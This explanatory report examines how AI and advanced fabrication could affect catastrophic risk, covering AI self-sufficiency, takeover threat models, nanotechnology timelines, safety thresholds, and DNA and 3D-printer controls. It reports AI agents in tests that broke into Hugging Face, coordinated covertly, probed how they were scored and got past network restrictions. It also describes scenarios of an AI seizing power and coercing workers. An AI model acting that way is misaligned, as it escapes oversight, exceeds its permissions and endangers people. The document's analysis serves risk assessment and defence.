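AI's role as an operator of machines is the least developed. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5 had planned more than 36,000 reactions in Ginkgo's robotic lab and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 per cent. People still prepared and loaded the supplies, and the work involved mixing small volumes of liquid, the task lab robots do best. Self-driving labs also still make only samples.

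An AI operator also replaces people who might refuse to help or might call the police. An AI can refuse too, but less reliably. In tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The safeguards should stop many such requests, but someone running a stolen copy of a model could leave them out.

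### How many people does an AI need?

If an AI system turned against humanity today, it would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debate how long this dependence will last. Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep running and expanding after every human had died. Such an AI would have to mine quartz, make chips, run power stations and repair its own robots.

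Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mostly because their software is poor, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind. Human hands have many touch sensors, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week can't replace a body that works for decades. Six years ago he saw delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

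Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her argument about profit is convincing for chip factories but weaker for their thousands of obscure suppliers, where a company has less to gain from automating a small, unusual job. She expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs.

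For a threat model, the number of people an AI needs is more useful than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. If a few thousand were enough, an AI could perhaps rely on people it had coerced or won over. If the work now takes 30 million people, automating 99 per cent of it would leave 300,000, and automating 99.99 per cent would leave 3,000. Lee doubts the number could fall that low, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. A mine in Chile that needs a person for 1 per cent of the work would still need someone there.

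General-purpose fabrication would weaken Lee's objection. Robots reduce the number of people needed at each site, and a fabricator that runs on common feedstocks would also reduce the number of sites. If the fabricator made its own motors, chips and spare parts from local materials, an AI would no longer need most of the mines, ports and specialist factories in today's supply chains. The AI would still need power and raw materials, but it might get both in one place.

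Until then, an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it could still seize power and keep people working. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew the elected government. The plotters needed soldiers to obey them, but they didn't have to replace Chile's workers. Chin thinks an AI might one day organise something similar remotely.

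Lee accepts that AI could run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything. Forethought imagines an industrial explosion starting in much the same way. But Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse. Refusing would have less effect as automation improves. It would also offer no protection against an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, or one that wrongly believes it can already manage without people.

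### Could an AI develop nanotechnology quickly?

Cotra also describes a route to self-sufficiency that doesn't depend on humanoid robots. Very capable AI systems might create tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, by directing people and robots in laboratory research. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a very fast version in a 2008 book chapter. A superintelligent AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made molecules from commercial firms and persuades someone to combine them. This produces a crude molecular machine that builds better ones. Yudkowsky imagined that the steps after solving protein folding might take about a week. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he presented a similar scenario as a lower bound on what such an AI could do.

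He argues that people think slowly and learn much less from each experiment than they could, so the history of science is a poor guide to how quickly a far better mind would progress. Such a mind might do years of thinking in hours and get a design right with very few tests. Biology already shows that proteins can work as molecular machines.

Part of Yudkowsky's scenario has since come true. AI became very good at predicting how proteins fold in 2020, and researchers now use it to design new proteins, but this hasn't led to a nanofactory. Because these are narrow tools, the lack of a nanofactory doesn't refute a claim about superintelligence, but it suggests that folding was a smaller part of the problem than the scenario implied. ARIA's programme exists because nobody yet knows how to make trillions of proteins assemble themselves into a useful material.

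Critics reply that thinking can't replace experiments, equipment and debugging. Lee expects work in the physical world to take longer than work on software, and he thinks self-repairing machines like living tissue might need a new approach that takes decades to develop. Simulations can replace some experiments, but accurate ones quickly require too much computing power as the number of atoms grows, and none will reveal a contaminated chemical or a badly made part.

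The dispute is easier to judge with a simple sum:

development time = thinking time + (rounds of experiments × time per round).

Suppose a project would take human researchers 20 years, with 12 spent thinking and 8 spent building equipment, running tests and finding faults. If AI made the thinking instant, the project would still take eight years. Running more experiments at once wouldn't help where each test depended on the result of the last. But an AI that chose its experiments better might need only a quarter as many rounds of building and testing, which would cut the eight years to two. If robots then completed each round in a third of the time, the project would take eight months.

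These numbers are invented, but they show why the reply doesn't settle the question. Experiments set a minimum time, which depends on how many rounds the AI needs and how good its laboratory is. A week seems far too short for a first nanofactory, because one failed batch could use it up. But it seems unsafe to rely on Lee's estimate of decades if AI improves both the choice of experiments and the machines that run them.

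Better fabrication would also shorten each round of development. A team that now waits six months for a special instrument might print one in an afternoon. Progress might therefore be slow until the first capable fabricator existed and much faster afterwards, so a slow start would not reliably indicate slow progress later.

### What the safety thresholds measure

AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards for models that cross them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

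The threshold for novel weapons applies to a stronger team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as past its threshold for known weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. The model performed much like the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards used for its other recent models. OpenAI has applied its own "High" biology level since July 2025, at first as a precaution. That level covers meaningful help to novices in making known threats,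 so it roughly matches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

Anthropic rewrote its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the change a weakening, because only help that replaces scarce experts now counts. His objection matters more if fabrication improves. The policy describes scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons, and if a machine changed which barrier mattered most, a test of expertise could become less informative.

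Researchers can measure uplift only with the equipment they have. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a single laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. This seems to imply that the same model could become more dangerous as machines improve, although that is an inference and does not appear in Anthropic's policy. Suppose a group needs both a working design and the ability to make it, and AI raises its chance of getting the design from 10 to 50 per cent. The other figures in the table are also invented.

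| Equipment | Chance of making the design | Success without AI | Success with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lab | 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2 points |
| Advanced robotic lab | 80% | 8% | 40% | 32 points |

The same AI adds 16 times as much risk with the better lab. It makes success five times as likely with either lab, so a study that reported only the ratio would not show this difference. Better machines could also reduce uplift. If a fabricator came with a library of dangerous designs, an AI adviser might add almost no risk, even though the total risk had risen.

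OpenAI comes closer to recognising this in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. There, one way for a model to reach the higher "Critical" level in biology is to be able to complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment. A model could therefore cross that threshold because the equipment improved. But OpenAI's listed reasons for a new assessment concern its own models and how it releases them, not new equipment elsewhere.

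Anthropic doesn't require a retest when new equipment appears either. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The regular reports must include any other factor material to the risk, which could include better fabricators, but Anthropic isn't required to look for them.

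Regular review may be enough for models that a company runs on its own computers, since new laboratory equipment usually takes years to spread. Review can't do much about models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. A model that seemed safe with the equipment of 2026 may still be in use with the equipment of 2036.

Anthropic's policy lists robotics, energy and weapons development among the fields where automated research could threaten international security, but for now Anthropic tests only for automated AI research. Its reasons are sensible, since AI research probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. But a model could become very good at designing factories or weapons before it could replace AI researchers, and no test under this threshold would measure that.

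### Can anyone assume that a networked lab is isolated?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so agents can do harm without intending to.

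It was one of several cases. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models.

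The published accounts describe computer systems, not factories or laboratories, but a networked lab is also a computer system that controls pumps and robot arms. Chin recalls Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet.

Breaking a machine is easier than making it produce something new. An intruder who wanted to make a dangerous product in a modern lab would need the right materials to be in stock and the staff not to notice what the machines were making. General-purpose fabrication would remove much of this protection, because it would use the same feedstocks for a kettle as for a weapon, and an automated site might have no staff present.

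Separate systems also give an intruder many targets. If there were 300 connected labs and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being broken into in a year, the chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The risks might not be independent, since many labs could use the same software and one flaw might open them all at once.

The delay in discovering an intrusion also matters. The Hugging Face attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. In those nine days, a robot factory that doubled once a year would grow by less than 2 per cent, while one that doubled every three days would grow eightfold. A nanofactory that doubled every 10,000 seconds, the upper limit given in *Nanosystems*, would have time for 77 doublings, so it would run out of feedstock long before anyone identified the attacker.

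Developers have started to test for this behaviour. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its tests now include scenarios modelled on real incidents, and that the new model is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the limits it has been given. The company acknowledges that the testing still has limitations. Even if a factory used a model that respected every limit in these tests, the factory's network would still be open to human hackers and other companies' agents.

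## Could defences be produced as fast as weapons?

With the right design files, a factory that an intruder could misuse to make weapons could also make defences against them, such as masks, air filters, sensors or parts for a damaged power station. Defenders would have an advantage in production because they could share their designs openly and use every machine in the country, while most attackers would have to work in secret. But somebody also has to invent the defence, test it, deliver it and persuade people to use it, and a faster machine helps much less with those steps.

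### Making a defence is only one step

In March 2020 a hospital in northern Italy ran short of a small plastic valve for its breathing equipment, and the supplier couldn't deliver more in time. Engineers from a local company copied the valve and 3D-printed about 100 of them in roughly a day. General-purpose fabrication would let a town do this for many more products. Some countries blocked exports of masks in 2020, but a town that could make its own from common feedstocks wouldn't have depended on those exports.

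Local production would help most when factory capacity limits supply. In 2025, electricity companies often waited more than two years for large transformers because few plants make them. If an attack destroyed dozens of transformers, a machine that could build one in a week might prevent a very long blackout.

Much of the delay with vaccines comes from testing. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and shipped the first doses for human trials six weeks later. The United States authorised the vaccine in December, 11 months after Moderna designed it. Making the trial doses instantly would have saved at most six weeks. Faster production would have mattered more in 2021, when doses were so scarce in the poorest countries that only about one in ten people there had received one by the end of the year.

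Better tools don't guarantee that a defence can be found. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-predicting AI may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. People also have to use the defence. If a mask prevents 90 per cent of its wearer's infections but only half the population wears one, masks directly prevent about 45 per cent of infections, and making more of them won't raise that figure.

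### What happens when both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is how the cost of causing a harm compares with the cost of preventing or surviving it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says the term has other meanings too, such as how much damage an attack does. Writers often express the balance as a fixed ratio, such as an attacker having to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio can change as both sides invest more. This matters here because cheap production would let both sides have far more of almost everything.

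In their model of software flaws, an attacker and a defender search the same program at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. If the program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the expected number of useful flaws is

A × (N − D)/N.

They also discuss a model of missile defence in which each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile. If A missiles face D interceptors and every surviving missile hits, the expected number of hits is

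A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

The table assumes 100 flaws, interceptors that work nine times in ten, and equal investment by both sides.

| Flaws found, or missiles fired, by each side | Flaws only the attacker knows | Missiles that hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 90 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

With software, more effort helps the attacker at first, because each side finds flaws that the other has missed. Later it helps the defender, who eventually finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they found the same pattern in a model of an army trying to break through a defended border. With missiles, more investment by both sides only helps the attacker. A defender probably can't build a wall of interceptors around a ship, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

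Four conditions are enough to produce the shift towards defence. First, a fully defended point is almost safe. Second, the defender can eventually defend every point fully. Third, the attacker can exploit gaps until then. Fourth, the attack fails overall if it fails at every point, but does real harm if it succeeds at even one.

Drone swarms might meet these conditions. Defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so they might fill the airspace as missiles can't. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. A whole country is harder to protect than a single ship. If it had 10,000 important sites and each needed 1,000 drones, protecting them all would take 10 million drones, or about 15 months of production at the capacity Ukraine claims. Until then, an attacker could target unprotected sites.

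Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that broad defences are better than narrow ones. A vaccine usually protects against one germ or a few related ones, and an attacker could pick another. Clean air helps against almost any germ that spreads through the air, and it doesn't have to protect everyone completely. If each infected person infects three others on average, an outbreak shrinks once protection prevents more than two-thirds of those infections. Filters that prevented 40 per cent of them and masks that prevented 45 per cent of the rest would be just enough, because each infected person would then infect an average of 0.99 others (3 × 0.6 × 0.55). Neither filters nor masks would stop mirror bacteria from spreading through soil and plants.

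If someone attacked a power grid through its computers, the software model would apply, and defenders might eventually find most of the flaws. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this assumes companies will invest in defence, which a small water company with no security staff may not do. In the more pessimistic model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender's early advantage can shrink as the defender invests more, because that investment also makes the attacker's spending more effective. Higher spending on both sides therefore doesn't reliably favour defence, even in software.

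### Thirty days of doubling

Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has only one round, in which both sides use everything they have. They expected that more rounds would usually leave the pattern unchanged, but had not explored this in depth. A one-round model can't show what happens when a harm multiplies while the defenders are still preparing.

Suppose a new disease starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days. In 30 days it doubles ten times, to about 100,000 cases. Suppose also that a defence takes 30 days to deploy: 5 to design, 15 to test, 5 to make and 5 to distribute. The table shows how much the disease grows before the defence arrives.

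| Preparation | Days until the defence arrives | Growth of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1,024-fold |
| Machines that make the defence instantly | 25 | About 320-fold |
| Design and testing finished beforehand | 10 | About 10-fold |
| Finished doses already in a warehouse | 5 | About 3-fold |
| Air filters already in use that slow doubling to every ten days | 30 | 8-fold |

Instant production saves only five days, so the disease still grows about 320-fold. Making the doses free wouldn't help either, because cost doesn't delay them. A defence that takes 30 days to deploy must be in stock or in use before the outbreak. The filters in the last row only slow the disease, but over the month they limit its growth slightly more than finishing design and testing in advance would.

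Delay matters for weapons too, because even a short head start gives a large advantage when production doubles every few days. To make up for a late start, a defender would need a stockpile of drones, a faster factory or a defence that uses fewer drones than the attack.

Computer security is also very sensitive to speed. In the model from *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a small change in the relative speed of detection matters as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. For example, if an intruder must get past five defences that each have an even chance of catching it, one intruder in 32 gets through. If faster detection raises each chance to two in three, only one in 243 does. Defenders can also slow intruders by limiting data transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Isolating patients similarly slows a disease, but it is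 much harder to do for a whole city.

### How quickly recent defences arrived

Two outbreaks in Uganda show how much preparation can help. In September 2022 the country declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, which is related to the best-known Ebola virus but has no approved vaccine. Experimental vaccines existed, but the first doses took 79 days to arrive, and by then there were too few cases to test them. When Uganda declared another outbreak of the virus on 30 January 2025, it already had doses and researchers had a trial plan, so they began vaccinating people four days later.

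The second outbreak ended in April 2025 after 14 confirmed and probable cases. Isolating patients and tracing their contacts may have been enough to end it, so this doesn't prove that the vaccine works. But preparation cut the wait by 75 days, which would be 25 doublings for the invented disease.

Infrastructure can recover quickly if the equipment survives. On 28 April 2025 a blackout hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and operators restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. They had plans for restarting the grid and power from hydroelectric plants and neighbouring countries. If an attack destroyed transformers, they would also need new ones, and the wait for those could be hundreds of times longer than the 2025 recovery.

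Ukraine's defence against drones took longer to scale up. Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones in 2022, and Ukraine first relied mainly on guns, missiles and electronic jamming. In mid-2025 its president set a target of 1,000 cheap interceptor drones a day, and early in 2026 officials said deliveries had passed that rate. Faster machines might have shortened those last months, but engineers still had to find designs that worked and crews had to learn to fly the drones.

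### Developing defences first

If defences take longer to prepare than weapons, it makes sense to start on them earlier. In 2002, Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce danger. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. He later argued that the order matters even if people will eventually develop every possible technology. If protection can't come first, he would keep the gap between the threat and the defence as short as possible. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest using the idea to guide research funding and regulation, and think it may be especially promising for synthetic biology and AI.

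The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a defence. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which protects cities but may make a country more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine could protect an army that planned to release the disease, although Nielsen thinks vaccines are defensive overall.

This objection applies strongly to fabricators, since one machine could make both the filter and the weapon, but less strongly to particular products. Better air filters would reduce ordinary disease and give an attacker very little, so governments could pay for them now without knowing whether anyone will build a nanofactory. But developing defences first can't solve the problem if destruction is still easier than defence once both are mature. Bostrom looks to much stronger policing and global governance for those cases.

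Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up defences that don't give more power to a central authority. He argues that if attacking is easy, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a "protector" who takes permanent control. He also thinks a general slowdown would be unstable, because whoever cheated would get ahead.

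Buterin is especially persuaded by the objection that there may be too little time to build good defences if superintelligent AI is only a few years away. In that case, governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology. His first proposal is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. If that weren't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Such central control is a large concession for a philosophy based on decentralisation, but it is hard to avoid if the danger grows faster than the defences.

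Shifting the balance only partway towards defence could also make things worse. In the two-state model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one. In the latter case, they need large arsenals to deter attack, and any wars are large too. This is a reason for caution about new weapons systems, but it has little bearing on masks or vaccine stockpiles, which protect people from diseases whether or not a state released them.

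### Using the time before a capability spreads

Defenders may get some warning even if the dangerous technology comes first. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced AI models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments can't prevent the capability's spread indefinitely, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability falls quickly. To illustrate, she imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

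Toner would use the buffer to stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, develop broad vaccines and antiviral drugs, and help infrastructure companies improve their security. She also supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, because they give defenders more time.

Her main caveat is that the buffer might be too short. This could be a much bigger problem with self-copying machines than with AI models or ordinary factory equipment. The first robot factories would probably be rare and expensive, which might give governments years to adapt. But if a fabricator copied itself every few days and its owners let the copies spread, the buffer might last only a month or two. A defence that took years to develop would then have to be ready before the first machine existed.

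Defences that work against many kinds of attack are easier to prepare in advance. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways society can adapt into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For a cyberattack on infrastructure, avoidance might include international agreements to catch the attackers, and defence might include AI tools that find and fix software flaws. Remedies include practice in restarting the grid and backup power for hospitals, which is useful whether the attacker used a computer virus, a drone or something nobody had thought of.

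Society may still adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people must understand the danger, institutions must be able to act and countries may have to cooperate. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood. A fabricator can't speed up such decisions, but governments can make some of them in advance by agreeing on how to test a vaccine, who will pay for it and who will receive the first doses.

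## What controls could be built into the machines and their supplies?

Many defences would take longer to prepare than a fast fabricator would take to make a weapon. Controls on the machines could give defenders more time. A manufacturer or a government could place controls at six points, and each has drawbacks for honest users.

| Point of control | What it could stop | Cost to honest users | Main way it fails |
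|---|---|---|---|
| Design file | Known dangerous designs | Blocked or delayed jobs, less privacy | New or altered designs |
| Permitted products | Anything nobody has approved | Long waits, fewer products | Approved parts that combine into something dangerous |
| Feedstock | Large-scale production | Higher prices, dependence on one supplier | Machines that run on common materials |
| Customer | Strangers with no good reason to buy | Paperwork, exclusion of newcomers | Trusted people who turn out to be dangerous |
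| Operating log | Repeated misuse by people who fear arrest | Exposure of private work | Nobody reads it in time |
| Service instead of ownership | Unsupervised use | Delay, loss of independence | A careless or hacked company |

### Screening DNA orders

Controls on made-to-order DNA are the most developed. A researcher sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and mails it. Many companies screen orders first. They compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, consider whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fill, delay or reject the order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

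Neither checking the order against a database nor checking the customer works well alone. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order pieces of dangerous viruses, so a match means little until the company knows who is ordering. Checking only the customer would let anyone at a respected laboratory order anything.

Sequence checks have mostly looked for resemblance to known threats, so they can miss a sequence that looks different but does the same harm. AI design tools may make such sequences easier to produce. Ram (2026) reported on 2 October, in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, that the US government's standard would change on 13 October to require companies to identify dangerous sequences by function rather than resemblance. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it. Function is the right thing to test for, but biologists often can't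 tell from a sequence what an unfamiliar protein will do. Companies that try to predict function will probably delay more harmless orders.

American policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has changed several times. The government first published guidance in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with this funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from companies that followed the framework. Those companies had to screen sequences and customers, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and protect their data, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

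On 5 May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, according to Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*. They missed the deadline by more than a year. In June 2026 scientists, former White House officials and the heads of leading AI companies urged Congress in an open letter to make screening and record-keeping mandatory (GEN, 2026). A new policy existed by 23 November, according to a Newsroom America summary of technology news.

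The new policy covers only federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable and recommends that Congress extend it to everyone. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar have proposed a law that would require the government to act on screening, and two members of the House have proposed a narrower one. Until Congress passes a law, companies that sell to universities have a commercial reason to screen, but those that sell only to private customers may not.

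Even a law that covered every American company would leave gaps abroad. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA providers, according to ChinaTalk. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful, because foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are also working on screening.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals for 2030 of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to get DNA cheaply and easily.

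Suppose 80 per cent of companies screen, and 90 per cent of those would catch a particular dangerous order. A buyer who chose a company at random would fail 72 per cent of the time, but one who knew which companies didn't screen would hardly ever fail. This is why Sentinel Bio also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning outsiders shouldn't be able to tell which companies might let an order through. But honest customers and journalists can't tell either, so a careless company is under less pressure to improve. Confidential inspections by a regulator would solve part of this problem.

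### Printers that block gun parts

Several American states have tried to apply a similar check to 3D printers, although printed guns are still rare among crime guns. Software would compare each design file with a library of gun parts and stop the printer if the file was too similar to one of them. New York and California passed such laws in 2026, but Washington did not.

| | New York | California | Washington (House Bill 2321) |
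|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Became law in May 2026 | Became law on 26 September 2026 | Died in March 2026 |
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | Printers that build objects in layers | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines |
| What must happen first | A working group must not find blocking infeasible | A standards body must publish a standard that shows blocking is feasible | Nothing |
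| Start of sales ban | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state issues rules or guidance | After 1 July 2027 |
| Main exemption | Licensed gunsmiths, with the attorney general's approval | Printers used only for film and theatre props | Printers made for and sold only to licensed gun makers |

New York's requirement may never take effect. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), the state has 90 days to convene a working group of experts, who then have a year to recommend standards. If they decide that blocking isn't technically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until they change their minds. Otherwise it has nine months to issue them, and the sales ban in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) begins a year later. If every step took the full time allowed,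 the process would take about three years. The number of home-made guns that American police traced more than quadrupled in a period that long.

California's law depends on ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), which reproduces the bill's text, the state must start checking for a suitable standard by July 2027. It has up to two years to issue rules or guidance after it finds one. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the state can stop looking.

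Earlier versions of the California bill were much stricter. They required manufacturers to vouch for each model and set fines of up to $25,000, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). They also made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). Lawmakers dropped these provisions, but they also dropped an exemption for industrial printers, so aerospace companies and hospitals may have to wait for the state to exempt them.

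The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have let a manufacturer put the check in the printer itself, in the only preparation software the printer would accept, or in several approved programs that identified themselves to the printer. The check would have had to withstand "a user with significant technical skill". The bill was dead by 12 March, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026).

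Washington did pass a different bill, HB 2320, which strengthened its law on home-made guns. The governor signed it on 24 March (Everytown, *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns*, 2026). The law focuses on a person's intent and has little effect on ordinary printing, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*. Colorado's new law likewise targets people who knowingly print working guns or parts. Such laws barely inconvenience honest users, but authorities can usually enforce them only after someone has broken them.

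### Can software tell what a shape is for?

Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that it is impossible to detect weapon parts reliably because they often have the same shape as harmless ones. His example is a model of a hand drill, which looks rather like a pistol. In the Associated Press report *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026), Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a part that turns a gun into a machine gun. The report also quotes an employee of a company that sells shape-matching software, who said the technology was mature and ready for this job.

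Shape-matching can find close copies of a known file, and many people who want a printed gun will download a popular design instead of inventing one. But it can't identify an unfamiliar part's purpose, because function also depends on the material and on what the owner attaches to the part. DNA synthesis companies have a similar problem with unfamiliar sequences, but they can ask the customer for an explanation.

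False alarms could far outnumber correct detections because so few print jobs are gun parts. There are more than 3 million 3D printers in the world, according to Lieb. Suppose each does 100 jobs a year and one job in 100,000 is a gun part, for a total of 3,000 gun parts a year. Software that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of other jobs would stop 2,850 gun parts and about 3 million harmless objects. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would still mean about ten false alarms for every gun part caught. Honest users whose jobs are repeatedly blocked will be tempted to switch the software off.

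Many hobbyists control their printers with Marlin or Klipper, free open-source programs that anyone may alter, so an owner can also remove any check built into them. Critics quoted in Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* fear that manufacturers would have to lock such programs out. Deeplinks' *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) adds that companies could use the lock to tie customers to their own products and collect their data. A law that allows open software mostly stops people who aren't trying very hard to get around it, but banning such software takes some control away from every user, though few misuse their printers.

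A maker quoted in Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* objected, "We don’t require lathes to phone home before turning metal." New York's definition does cover lathes that follow a digital file. The objection is still somewhat persuasive for guns, since most gun violence involves factory-made weapons, but it would be much less persuasive for a machine whose misuse could kill millions of people.

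The head of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that his group supported the New York and California proposals but that "it's not going to work", because criminals would change their designs or print elsewhere. He may well be right about determined criminals. The laws also cover only sales and deliveries, so they don't apply to printers people already own. Even so, blocking might stop some teenagers from printing a pistol from a downloaded design, which may be enough to justify a cheap, accurate check.

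### Nanofactories with a limited range

Drexler proposes controlling APM by letting people have nanofactories that can make only a safe range of products. The idea goes back to *Engines of Creation*, where he described "limited assemblers". Researchers would do more open-ended work inside small sealed laboratories that would let information out but destroy their contents if anyone broke in.

A manufacturer could limit what a machine makes through software, by having it accept only approved files, or through hardware, by leaving out some of its tools. Hardware limits are harder to remove. If a nanofactory has no tool for handling a certain element, no design file can make it use that element. But hardware limits can't always separate harmful products from useful ones, because a medicine and a poison may be held together by the same chemical bonds.

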